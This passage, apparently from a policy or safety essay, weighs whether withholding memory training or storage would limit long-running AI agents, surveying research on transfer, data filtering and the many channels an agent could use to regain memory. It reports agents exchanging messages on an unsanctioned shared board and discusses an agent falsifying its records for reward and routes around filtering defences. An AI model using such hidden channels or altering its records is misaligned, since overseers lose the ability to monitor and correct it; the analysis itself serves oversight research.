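DeChant gives a separate reason to favour restricting storage, which is that the restriction would last longer. An agent with internet access can look up public facts and learn new skills from examples, so developers will struggle to keep either from it. But no website describes what the agent itself has done. DeChant argues that if people control the records of an agent's past, its own history is the easiest kind of information to keep from it. The same reasoning implies that an agent could learn something about note-taking from a published guide, which counts against withholding training. Both points assume that the agent can't leave itself a record somewhere its overseers don't control.

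### The argument that neither restriction limits much

1. Code in the harness can do most of what a skilled model would do with its notes.
2. A long context window can do most of what a store would do.
3. Developers who want long-running agents will use whichever of these the restriction leaves open.

The experiments support the first premise for some decisions, such as removing duplicates and inserting notes automatically. It is harder to write code that judges which facts will matter later or which notes are out of date. A harness can use a second model to make those judgements, but that model then needs the memory-management skill.

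DeChant gives three reasons to doubt the premise about long windows. An agent would have to reprocess its whole history at every step. Agents may eventually run for decades, and their histories would then be too long for any window. And models have tended to perform worse as their input grows.

To see the size of the first problem, suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens to its history at each step and rereads all of it every time. Over 1,000 steps it reads

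$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 1{,}000) = 500{,}500{,}000$$

tokens, and at that point it has filled a million-token window. An agent that sees its last 16 steps and 4,000 tokens of notes reads 20 million over the same period. Developers can reduce the cost of rereading by storing intermediate computations, but the window still fills up, and the Pokémon runs lasted tens of thousands of steps.

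Even when the full history fits in the context window, a selective memory may work better. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Need Memory Control Over More Context*, reports less hallucination and drift in agents with a compressed, controlled memory than in agents that replay the transcript. A developer would fall back on replaying the transcript if a rule forbade stored notes.

The claim that neither restriction limits much is most plausible for narrow restrictions, such as one that removes a product's official memory tool but leaves the file system available. Most harnesses that make up for missing memory do so by saving something, such as a task list or a log. If the rule against storage covers those files, the harness can't use them. If it doesn't, the agent still has external memory.

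### What the agent loses and how long the loss lasts

Those who favour withholding training and those who favour withholding storage may both be right, because a "stronger" restriction can mean one that lowers performance more while it holds or one that is harder to undo.

Let $S(m, k)$ be an agent's score in a fixed harness, where $m$ is 1 if it has storage and $k$ is 1 if it has the skill, and each is otherwise 0. The agent starts with both. Losing storage costs $S(1,1) - S(0,1)$, and losing the skill costs $S(1,1) - S(1,0)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

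$$S(1,0) - S(0,1)$$

If the skill is useless without storage, then $S(0,1) = S(0,0)$, and the difference becomes $S(1,0) - S(0,0)$, which is how much notes help an unskilled agent. Removing storage therefore does at least as much immediate harm as removing the skill, unless an unskilled agent does worse with notes than without them.

The scores below are invented, and each is the number of tasks solved out of 100.

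| Case | Neither | Skill only | Storage only | Both | Loss without storage | Loss without skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled notes help a little | 30 | 30 | 45 | 70 | 40 | 25 |
| Unskilled notes mislead | 30 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Skill also helps without storage | 30 | 50 | 45 | 70 | 20 | 25 |

When unskilled notes mislead the agent, withholding the skill is the more severe restriction only until a developer notices the problem. The developer could then switch the notes off and the agent would score 30, so the loss would be 40 under either restriction. Switching the notes off would not close the gap in the last row, where the skill improves the agent's summaries as well as its files, so a skilled agent without storage beats an unskilled one with it.

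The table assumes that an agent has either all of the skill or none of it, but withholding memory training may remove only part of it. Suppose that in the first case a capable model gets 60% of the benefit of the skill from general ability. It scores $45 + 0.6 \times 25 = 60$, so withholding the training lowers the score by 10 tasks instead of 25, while withholding storage lowers it by 40. Withholding training has less effect on models that already manage memory well without it.

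The ranking can reverse when we account for how long each restriction lasts. A restriction's total effect is its loss multiplied by the number of days until somebody undoes it. With the losses in the first row, suppose users restore storage after two days but need 60 days to train the skill. The storage restriction then has a total effect of $40 \times 2 = 80$ and the training restriction $25 \times 60 = 1{,}500$. The training restriction has the larger total effect whenever it lasts more than 1.6 times as long as the storage restriction. If fine-tuning restored the skill in an afternoon while a company kept storage locked for a year, the storage restriction would have both the larger loss and the larger total effect. These durations are invented, like the scores, and the real ones depend on how each restriction would fail.

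A storage restriction alone also leaves the skill in the weights. In the first case, one script that adds a folder immediately raises the score from 30 to 70. If the developer had withheld both the training and the storage, the agent would still start at 30, but the script would raise its score only to 45. Withholding the training as well would therefore not lower the score further while the storage restriction held, and it would limit the damage if that restriction failed.

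### The case for restricting neither

Memory is useful for ordinary work, and either restriction would affect harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Herd compares an agent without memory to a person with severe amnesia, who could do simple office tasks by following written instructions. A supervisor would have to write down every exception for that person in advance, whereas a colleague who can remember needs to be told only once, for example, that people often swap two fields on a form.

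Developers already offer long-term memory in consumer products. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, lists seven that have it, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and all but Mistral's have it on by default. If only one company withheld memory, it would probably lose customers to the others without making long-running agents any rarer. This is a reason not to act alone, but a weaker argument against a rule that binds every developer.

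The safety argument for leaving memory in place is that people can read and correct written notes. DeChant thinks an agent's memories could help people monitor what it does out of their sight and explain why it did it. He sets four conditions: people can interpret the memories, people can add or delete them, the memory store can be separated from the rest of the system, and the agent can't edit it. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) similarly calls for a record of when and why the agent created or changed each memory, and from which interaction. An error in the weights is harder to correct than a false line in a file, and DeChant points out that methods for removing information from weights are still unreliable.

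If a ban on storage led developers to train an agent's experience into its weights instead, the agent would still remember, but its memories would be harder to inspect. Withholding training in note-taking would leave agents writing notes that people are less likely to read. A person could check Fable 5's whole Pokémon folder in an hour or two, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was more than 20 times as long. Training doesn't guarantee readable notes, however, because a reward for finishing the task favours whatever notes the model can use, and a shorthand that only the model understands might work just as well.

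Readable notes also offer no protection if nobody can access them or act on them. *FORGETMENOT* separates memory that users can see from internal memory that may stay hidden. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, finds few studies of access control, rollback or secure deletion. It also notes that most benchmarks score only task success, which gives developers little reason to work on these features.

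DeChant's last condition, that an agent can't edit its memories, is hard to combine with good note-taking. He wants to stop an agent from falsifying its record, for instance to earn an undeserved reward. But an agent that can't edit its notes can't correct false notes or remove outdated ones, both of which memory training teaches. A developer could avoid this conflict by keeping both a log that the agent can't alter and working notes that it can. People could then check the notes against the log.

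## Whether a model kept from memory training would stay unskilled

The case for withholding memory training assumes that a model rarely learns the skill in other ways and that few people can add it later. If either assumption is wrong, a model trained without any note-taking exercises might still keep good notes, either at release or soon after a customer works on it.

### What other training already teaches

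Pretraining text contains many notes and records written for later use, such as server logs, shift handovers, meeting minutes and software documentation. A developer could try to filter them out, but fragments would get through, and these can be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

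Training on code teaches the mechanics of note-taking. A model that learns to program also learns to create files, search a directory and read a project's history. It practises writing comments for readers who don't know what the author knew.

Neither kind of training gives the model feedback on whether its own notes worked. RL on tasks longer than the context window does, so a developer can train the skill without meaning to.

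This incidental practice may teach the skill slowly. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, estimate how much a final reward reveals about a single memory operation. Suppose the reward $R$ is a constant plus the contributions $c_1, \dots, c_K$ of $K$ operations, which are uncorrelated and equally variable. If training compares each reward with a baseline $b$, the strength of the signal about operation $i$, relative to the noise, is

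$$\mathrm{SNR}_i = \frac{|\mathbb{E}[c_i]|}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R-b)}} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Their episodes averaged about 37 operations, so the signal for each operation was about a sixth as clear as it would have been alone. Measuring each operation's value equally well would take 37 times as many episodes. They present this as a rough estimate, and a coding task would add more noise from edits and commands unrelated to memory.

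Results from one experiment fit the estimate. Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to manage notes on long conversations, while a separate, fixed model answered questions from the notes. With the sparsest of three reward designs, accuracy was 63.4%, slightly below the 65.1% of the larger system that had taught it. Accuracy rose to 70.2% with more feedback on which notes the answering model used, and to 77.5% when the training code also deleted a note and checked whether the answer changed. A developer who avoids such detailed feedback would probably get a weaker note-taker, though not necessarily an unskilled one.

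The CompactionRL experiments come closest to measuring whether other training improves memory skills. Ordinary RL made GLM-4.7-Flash worse at working with summaries, but it raised GLM-4.5-Air's score with summaries by 2.7 points and its score without them by only half a point. GLM-4.5-Air may have become better at working from a summary as well as at programming, though 2.7 points is only about five tasks. If writing notes is a fairly separate skill, as Letta found, ordinary training probably improves how well a model reads notes more than how well it writes them.

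### From one memory task to another

If training on one memory task improves memory use everywhere, a developer can't safely teach a model to take notes on long documents, because the model might use the same skill to run a project for weeks. Someone trying to get around the restriction could also restore the skill by training on whichever memory task took the fewest resources.

*Learning How to Remember* (2026) tests this with a "memory copilot", a model that organises an agent's experience for later use. One copilot was trained on household chores in ALFWorld, another on science experiments in ScienceWorld, and a third on both.

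| Copilot | Score on ScienceWorld | Score on ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.18 | 56.33 |
| Trained on ScienceWorld | 29.17 | 61.19 |
| Trained on ALFWorld | 27.43 | 71.64 |
| Trained on both | 29.85 | 69.40 |

The copilot trained on ALFWorld improved ScienceWorld results by 83% as much as ScienceWorld's own copilot did. The ScienceWorld copilot improved ALFWorld results by only 32% as much as ALFWorld's own, perhaps because it had less training data. These figures may overstate transfer, since the baseline seems to have no copilot, and an untrained copilot might also have helped.

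*EvoDisco* (2026) also lacks a comparison with an untrained network. It trains a small network to choose memory operations. The version trained on ALFWorld was tested on three other benchmarks, and on each it scored only 2.0 to 4.4 points below the version trained on that benchmark. Without the untrained comparison, we can't tell whether the ALFWorld training helped or whether the choice of operation hardly mattered.

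*MemComposer* (2026) uses a better baseline, a search that retrieves the five most similar memories. Its trained model assembles stored memories for an agent that handles customer-service requests. The model trained on memories the agent had written, and the researchers then gave it memories written by other models. On average, the share of tasks the agent solved on all four attempts was 9.1 points higher than with the search. With memories from the much stronger GPT-5.4, the advantage was 7.5 points. One of the two domains in this comparison was retail, where the model had trained, so the result shows transfer to new memories more clearly than transfer to new tasks.

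Jia and colleagues found a larger loss. They trained their note-taker on one benchmark and then tested it on LongMemEval, another test of memory for conversations. It scored 58.4%, while a version trained for LongMemEval scored 79.0%. Adapting the categories in the first version's store raised its score to 71.2% without retraining. Most of the apparent loss of skill therefore came from a mismatch between the store's layout and the new material, which a developer can fix by hand.

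AgeMem and Mem-α improved on tasks outside their training, which suggests that memory skill is not entirely narrow. In *Learning How to Remember*, a copilot trained on both ScienceWorld and ALFWorld scored slightly above the ScienceWorld specialist and about two points below the ALFWorld specialist. The strongest sign that memory skill is narrow is that some researchers train a separate model for each environment, as Wu and colleagues did for three games in AutoMem. But that choice doesn't show that one model could not have served all three.

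Some of this transfer may come from habits that suit benchmarks. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) warns that a model rewarded only for final answers may exploit regularities in a benchmark without its memory becoming more faithful or traceable. Such a habit would help on two tests that ask similar questions about similar conversations, but it might not help on a month-long engineering project.

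### Removing the skill but keeping its parts

Memory skill seems to consist largely of abilities that a model needs for other tasks. Choosing what to record requires judging relevance, and recording it briefly requires summarising. Looking up a note before acting is a form of planning. Recognising that a note is stale requires comparing it with what the agent now sees, much as it would compare two conflicting documents. If a developer removed these abilities, the model would be bad at most office work.

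A model that has all of these abilities might still lack the habit of using them on its own notes at the right time. It might be able to summarise anything on request and still not record the iron deposit, because it never learned in training that it would forget. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar gap on Anthropic's database test, where it often didn't open its notes until instructed to. Withholding memory training could plausibly leave such gaps, but they are easier to fill than a missing ability.

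A proper test of whether memory management is a separate skill would compare two copies of a model, only one of them given memory training, that are equally good at summarising, planning and judging relevance within a single context window. If the untrained copy were much worse at work spanning many windows, that would show a separate skill. But if it caught up after reading a page of instructions, the difference would be mostly habit.

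To keep the habit from forming, a developer would have to give up at least:

- exercises designed to teach note-taking
- RL on any task that continues after a compaction or a cleared window
- RL on shorter tasks in which the model can write a file and benefit from reading it later
- fine-tuning on transcripts of other agents that keep notes well

Dropping the dedicated exercises would make an ordinary coding agent only slightly worse, but dropping RL on tasks too long for one context window would do more harm. In CompactionRL, that training raised scores a few points above ordinary RL on tasks with at most three compactions. The loss would probably be greater on longer projects, where the model would also miss practice at recovering from its own early mistakes. A very long context window would let a developer train on some of these projects without compaction, but each step would take much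 more compute. Banning file-writing from RL would be the hardest restriction to accept, since programmers and other office workers routinely write files.

An option that sacrifices less performance is to train on long tasks but ignore the notes when updating the weights. Rathi and Radford use a similar technique in pretraining, called loss masking, in which the model reads the unwanted text but is not trained to predict it. One version of CompactionRL excluded summaries from the weight updates in this way, and it scored 1.5 to 1.9 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5 to 7.8 points lower on Terminal-Bench than with full memory training.

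Masking the summaries would leave part of the skill in place, because the model would still learn to use their contents. Rathi and Radford recognise a similar weakness in their own method, since a model that reads masked text can still form useful representations of it. They also tested replacing the unwanted words with a placeholder. Doing the same to an agent would mean hiding its notes from it, and it could not do the long task without them.

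### How well withheld knowledge resists later training

Research on filtered pretraining data offers the best evidence about how long a model goes without a capability withheld from its training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter discarded any document containing two or more listed keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models knew little about the subject and performed normally on unrelated tests.

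The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, whereas several hundred steps or fewer are enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. So leaving knowledge out from the start protects much better than teaching it and then trying to suppress it.

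Rathi and Radford filtered individual words and phrases about medicine instead of whole documents, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They express the effect as a slowdown in training:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

$C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the computing power used to train the filtered model, and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}$ is the amount an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown, $C_{\text{filtered}}/C_{\text{unfiltered}}$, was more than 7,000 with word-level filtering and about 30 with document-level filtering. A model that had learned medicine and then undergone "unlearning", a procedure meant to erase that knowledge, relearned medicine with one thirteenth as much fine-tuning text as the model trained with the word-level filter needed.

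If memory skill behaved like medical knowledge, withholding it would be a strong restriction. There are several reasons to think it doesn't.

Facts about a virus are precise, and a model can't work them out from general ability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for such knowledge because only a small part of the training text contains it. They contrast this knowledge with propensities, such as a tendency to produce toxic text, which don't require precise knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. Checking a file before acting looks more like a propensity than precise knowledge, since it requires no rare information.

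Filtering also requires a way to recognise the text to remove. Rathi and Radford's classifier recognises medical text by its content, but they caution that it targets knowledge and may miss text that builds the capability in less obvious ways. Memory skill has no distinctive vocabulary to filter by, since text that teaches a model to judge what matters might be a detective story or a bug report.

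Restoring the knowledge requires suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues think this may be a greater obstacle than computing power. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Memory exercises are much cheaper to make, because a developer can take any long document, ask about something near the beginning and score the answer automatically. Jia and colleagues used software to generate their practice questions from the conversations.

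### What it takes to add the skill later

The biology fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 24,453 documents and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, but it largely failed. Memory training has succeeded with far less data. Yan and colleagues used only 152 questions to train Memory-R1.

The number of questions understates the computing involved, because in RL a model attempts each question many times. Du describes the cost of training a model to manage its own memory as substantial. Improving a model's answers about conversations is also a much smaller achievement than preparing it to run a project for weeks. Nobody had tried to keep the models in Memory-R1 from learning to manage memory, so they may have needed less training than a model whose developer had tried.

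Still, one would expect the difference in data if the base models already had most of the necessary abilities and only had to use them more consistently. A model that knows nothing about a virus, by contrast, has to learn each fact separately.

Adding the skill could also become easier over time, because once one model keeps good notes, others can learn by imitating it. Gou describes ACON, a system that refines its instructions for summarising by studying tasks that an agent completed with its full history but failed with a compressed one. It then trains smaller models to produce the same kind of summaries. A developer who withheld memory training from one model would therefore also have to worry about it learning the skill from good examples produced by other developers' models.

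How many people could do this training depends on what they have access to:

| Who | What they can train | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | all the weights | its own policy, or a rule that binds it |
| A customer with fine-tuning access | usually a small add-on, through the developer's service | the developer's checks on training data |
| Anyone with published weights | all the weights, or an add-on such as LoRA | computing power and expertise |
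| Anyone who can only send prompts | a separate model that handles the notes | the extra cost, and a poor fit between the two models |

A developer that screens customers' fine-tuning would have trouble detecting memory training. Biology papers are easy to recognise, but exercises in answering questions about long documents look like any company's training data. The developer could refuse all RL on tasks that span several context windows, but that would also turn away customers who only wanted a better support agent.

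People who can only send prompts to a model can still pair it with a separate model trained to manage its notes. Jia and colleagues kept their answering model fixed and trained only the small note-taker. *MemComposer* remained useful when paired with an agent built on a different model. Meta's trained memory agent also helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the gain was small. Keeping the skill out of a model's weights therefore doesn't necessarily keep it out of agents that use the model. A separate note-taker's notes may be less useful than notes the main model wrote itself, because the note-taker has to predict what the main model will need.

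### Instructions in place of training

O'Brien and colleagues found a way to get around filtering without any training. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the relevant summary was in the prompt, even though they had never learned the facts in training.

Instructions could also make up for missing memory training. Zhang and colleagues developed MemSkill's note-taking instructions with LLaMA-3.3-70B, then gave them to Qwen3-Next-80B. On questions about long conversations, the second model scored 36.2 with the four basic instructions and 54.1 with the full set. The second model's weights never changed, and the small network that chose its instructions had learned to do so with the first model.

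A fact in the prompt answers the question directly, but a written instruction about note-taking helps only if the model applies it at the right step, perhaps hundreds of steps later. AutoMem's untrained model often failed to do this. Du also points out that controlling memory through prompts depends on how well a model follows instructions, so written guidance should replace training more fully in strong models than in weak ones.

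Guidance also has to match the task. The instructions MemSkill developed for conversations emphasise dates and the order of events, while those for household chores emphasise where objects are. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a second agent studied failures on 16 tasks and turned its findings into reusable memory. This memory raised success on 86 new tasks by 9 to 17 points, but only where they still produced the same kind of failure. It made no measurable difference on airline customer-service tasks, where such failures were largely absent.

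O'Brien and colleagues found a partial defence against supplied knowledge. Circuit-breaking, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, stopped models from using the biology summaries even when the summaries contained the answer. But no model they tested resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text. Applying the method to memory would mean disrupting a model's response to its own notes, which are text describing an earlier situation. A model that could no longer use such text would probably also struggle to use similar text from other people, such as a colleague's handover email.

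## Whether a model denied storage would stay without it

An agent denied storage can regain it without any retraining if it can write text somewhere that will still be there in its next session. Most agents that do useful work already have several such places.

### Places where text can outlast a session

Suppose a coding agent learns on Friday that upgrading a library breaks the login page. With a dedicated memory tool, it can write that down in its memory folder. Without one, it can write the same note in any file it can edit, a code comment, a commit message, or the team's issue tracker. If the agent can't write anywhere, the program that runs it may have saved Friday's conversation and can load it on Monday. Failing that, the user can paste the agent's last message into a new chat.

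Vendors market only the first of these as memory, but all of them let the agent retrieve the same sentence on Monday. A saved conversation doesn't require the model to take notes. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) uses saved conversations as the alternative to a memory system. The harness passes the raw histories, some of which exceed 100,000 tokens, to models such as GPT-5-mini.

A dedicated tool is also easy to copy. A developer can reproduce Anthropic's memory tool by writing a function for each of its six file operations. Anthropic explains that Claude reads whatever text the functions return, so the developer can choose the wording. The open-source project Spring AI Community offers a toolkit with much the same six operations, meant for facts an agent will need next week or next month. A cruder version needs only two operations, one to add a line to a file and one to load the whole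 file into the next prompt.

### Who holds the notes

The developer's own program stores the notes for Anthropic's memory tool, so the directory in Claude's requests doesn't have to exist. The developer can map it to a folder for each user, database entries or encrypted files.

If Anthropic withdrew the tool, the developer would still have every note. The developer could define an ordinary tool with the same operations and put Anthropic's instructions about memory into the prompt by hand. Claude might use the substitute less skillfully if Anthropic had trained it on the official tool, but it would still have storage.

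A provider has more control when it runs the whole agent. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the notes are files that the agent reads and edits with ordinary commands. A developer can make a store read-only for some agents, see which session made each change, and restore an earlier version. Anthropic could switch this store off, but developers who had already exported the files could still use the notes elsewhere.

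Other companies sell memory for agents built on any model. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes two products besides Mem0: Letta, which divides memory into tiers as an operating system does, and Zep, which records how facts relate and change over time. It also argues that such systems are all designed on the assumption that the model will act on what they retrieve, and that over long sessions the model often doesn't. A customer can therefore buy storage for a model that lacks the skill to use it.

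Cloudflare's *Agents that remember* (2026) announced a similar service in April, at first for a limited group of customers. Before a harness compacts its context, it sends the conversation to Cloudflare, whose software extracts facts, events, instructions and tasks and removes duplicates. The model can also store, look up, list or forget individual memories. The service works with coding agents such as Claude Code and with custom harnesses, and several agents can share one store. Cloudflare promises that customers can export everything, because many worry about being tied to one vendor. A company could keep its notes in a service like this when it switches models, so one model provider's refusal to offer memory would be only an inconvenience.

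### What a provider can withhold

A provider has the most control in its own chat product, where it runs the harness and chooses the tools. It can remove the memory feature, stop the model from writing files, and delete old conversations, but it can't easily stop users from pasting in text from earlier sessions. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so a user of a model with a million-token window could paste in roughly 2,500 pages. The pasted text looks like any other document, so a filter that rejected it would also reject ordinary requests to summarise a report.

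Pasting keeps a person involved, which is what people who want to limit long-running agents are asking for. Someone has to choose what to carry over each morning and start the next session. The restriction would then fail to deny the model memory but still serve part of its purpose, at least until the user wrote a script to do the pasting.

Developers who use a model through a programming interface already have the transcript. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that each request contains all the previous conversation plus the new message, so the developer's program normally stores the conversation to continue it. The provider could shorten the context window or refuse certain tools, but it couldn't tell whether the text in a request came from an earlier session.

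A provider has some control over the model's private reasoning. Anthropic's interface attaches a cryptographic signature to each block of reasoning and returns an error if a developer sends back an altered block. A provider could presumably use a similar check to reject reasoning from an earlier session. Losing that reasoning might make an agent perform worse, since GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup that preserved its reasoning. But the developer could still save everything the model wrote outside those blocks and send it back as ordinary text.

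A developer that has published a model's weights can't withhold storage from the model. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of managing context with open-weight models. All seven methods run in code outside the model, and anyone with the weights could add a folder of notes in the same way.

### How far a long context window replaces stored notes

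If the whole history fits in the context window, the agent may not need stored notes. Windows of a million tokens are now standard for leading models. Anthropic gives that figure for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. In November 2026, Morph, a company that sells AI services to developers, listed the same size for Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1, and 1.05 million for GPT-6.2 Astra, in its *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)*.

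By a rough estimate, a million-token window would hold nine or ten programming problems, one after another, of the kind used in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026). The paper reports that the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem. That total probably counts the same text again each time the model rereads it, which would make the average context about 52,000 tokens per turn. If the context grows steadily from almost nothing, it ends at about twice that, or 104,000 tokens.

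Models have also become much better at finding things in a full context window. In one OpenAI test, a model must pick out one of eight similar passages hidden in a long text. The table shows percentage scores at two ranges of text length. The GPT-5.4 scores come second-hand from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
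|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |

*Long Context Benchmarks* warns that scores from different sources aren't comparable, because testers let models reason for different lengths of time. Even so, the improvement is too large to dismiss. Cloudflare called context rot an unsolved problem in April, before Astra's release, and Astra comes close to solving it on this test.

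A model can find a passage in a long context more easily than it can work well in one full of its own earlier attempts. Xia and colleagues gave four open-weight models questions that required long searches, with context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. As the context grew, the models increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer they admitted was unconfirmed, long before the window was full. On BrowseComp, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's attempts ended this way. Prompting the model to keep searching lowered that only to 57.8%.

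Shortening the context helped much more. When GLM-4.7 summarised its history every time it reached 32,000 tokens, only 1.4% of attempts ended in one of those two ways, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 49.0%. Qwen3.5-397B did best when it handed parts of the search to copies of itself that returned only their conclusions, which raised its accuracy from 35.0% to 54.0%. Some of GLM-4.7's gain came from searching for longer, since it made 62.8 tool calls per question with summaries and 27.7 without. Neither method uses a separate store, so a ban on storage that still allowed summaries would not remove these gains.

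*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found the opposite effect in simpler tasks, such as tracking several account balances through a series of transactions. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third when the model saw the full history, and by half when it saw only recent messages and a short record of the current state. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps causes the decline, rather than the length of the text. The models were small or old by late 2026 standards, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, but *ProgramDistill* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding tasks. Problems that needed more dependent repairs remained harder even among runs with similar context lengths.

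The two results may differ because of what the agent loses when its context shrinks. Most of a long search consists of dead ends, so the agent can do without the details. In a ledger, every transaction affects the final balance, so an error in a summary carries through to the end. If every extra step adds a chance of error, neither a longer window nor a folder of notes will remove that risk, unless the agent uses the notes to check its work.

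Cost also limits how far a long window can replace notes. According to Morph, filling a million-token window costs $0.10 on the cheapest model it lists and $8.00 on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. At the higher price, an agent that took 1,000 steps with a nearly full window would cost about $8,000, though providers charge less for recently processed text. Clearing out old material is cheaper. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that having the harness delete old tool results cut token use by 84% in a 100-turn web search test and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have exceeded the window.

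OpenAI evidently still expects external memory to help Astra, even though Astra is one of the best long-context models. Because compaction can lose details, OpenAI added a feature to Codex, its coding agent, that lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search the earlier windows for anything the notes missed. OpenAI introduced the feature as an experiment and planned to make it the default within weeks.

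### Work that no window covers

A longer context window can't replace storage for work that spans several sessions, because each session begins with an empty window and a saved transcript is itself external memory. Du adds that with only a window, an agent can't select from months of history, and its operators can't delete particular memories or control who can read them.

In *MemoryArena*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built tasks of 2 to 16 interdependent sessions. In one, an agent buys a television and must later choose a stand that fits it. In another, it plans a trip for one traveller, then others join with requests such as having dinner with Rebecca on the second day. An agent that has lost the earlier sessions can't know which dinner is meant.

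The average length of these tasks ranges from about 14,000 to 122,000 tokens, so they would fit in a modern context window. Yet completion rates were low for both long-context agents and agents with external memory. Having the record was evidently not enough, because the agent also had to work out which earlier choices limited the present one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a related problem in which an agent becomes less reliable as irrelevant sessions accumulate alongside the one it needs, well before its store is full. A harness that reloaded every past session into a million-token window could have the same problem.

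Shared work is also hard to fit into one context window. If ten agents work on the same codebase, what one learns about the login page reaches the others only through something they can all read. The same applies to an agent that takes over when another fails.

### What an effective denial would take

An agent denied storage would stay without it only if none of its tools could write anything a later session could read, nobody reloaded a saved transcript or summary, and every session ended in a complete reset.

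The restriction on tools would have to cover far more than memory folders. An agent that can edit code, update a ticket, send an email or add a calendar entry can leave itself a reminder. It may do so without intending to get around a rule, since commenting code is good programming practice. Agents can also find channels that nobody planned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in a test exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned shared board.

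The restriction on transcripts would have to apply to people as well as software. A harness that saves conversations for debugging could use them to restore the agent's memory, and so could a user who keeps them in a text file. An operator could keep logs for its own monitoring if it made sure they never reached the model again. Deleting the logs would be a safer way to deny the agent memory, but then nobody could check what it had done.

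Without enforced resets, an agent could stay in one session. At the pace estimated for Qwen3-Coder-Next, about 670 new tokens per turn, a million-token window lasts roughly 1,500 turns, and compaction would extend the session without limit. To prevent this, the harness would have to clear the window after a fixed amount of work and pass no summary to the next session. How much an agent could do alone would then depend mainly on how often the harness cleared the window.

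A company that runs the model, the harness and the tools could enforce all three conditions, but it could also quickly drop them if customers complained. A company that sells access through an API would have to rely on its customers to delete transcripts and would have trouble checking that they did. If the weights are published, whoever runs the model decides whether it gets storage, so denying it storage would require a rule that binds operators.

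These conditions would rule out much of what companies now want agents for. *Agent Memory* (2026) lists assistants that follow a user's preferences over weeks, coding agents that keep a project's context between sessions, and research agents that gather evidence over a long investigation. Anthropic's customers describe similar uses. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, credits memory with 97% fewer first-attempt errors in its agents, and Wisedocs, which checks documents, says memory made verification 30% faster. Both figures come from a product announcement, not controlled measurements, but they suggest what customers would lose without memory.

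Software development would suffer most, because an agent can't continue a program without reading what earlier sessions wrote. A programmer could still ask for a single function and paste it into the project. A bank could have an agent summarise each day's complaints, but for the agent to follow one complaint for a month, an employee would have to supply the history every time. The ban on reloading transcripts would forbid this if the history came from the agent's own earlier sessions.
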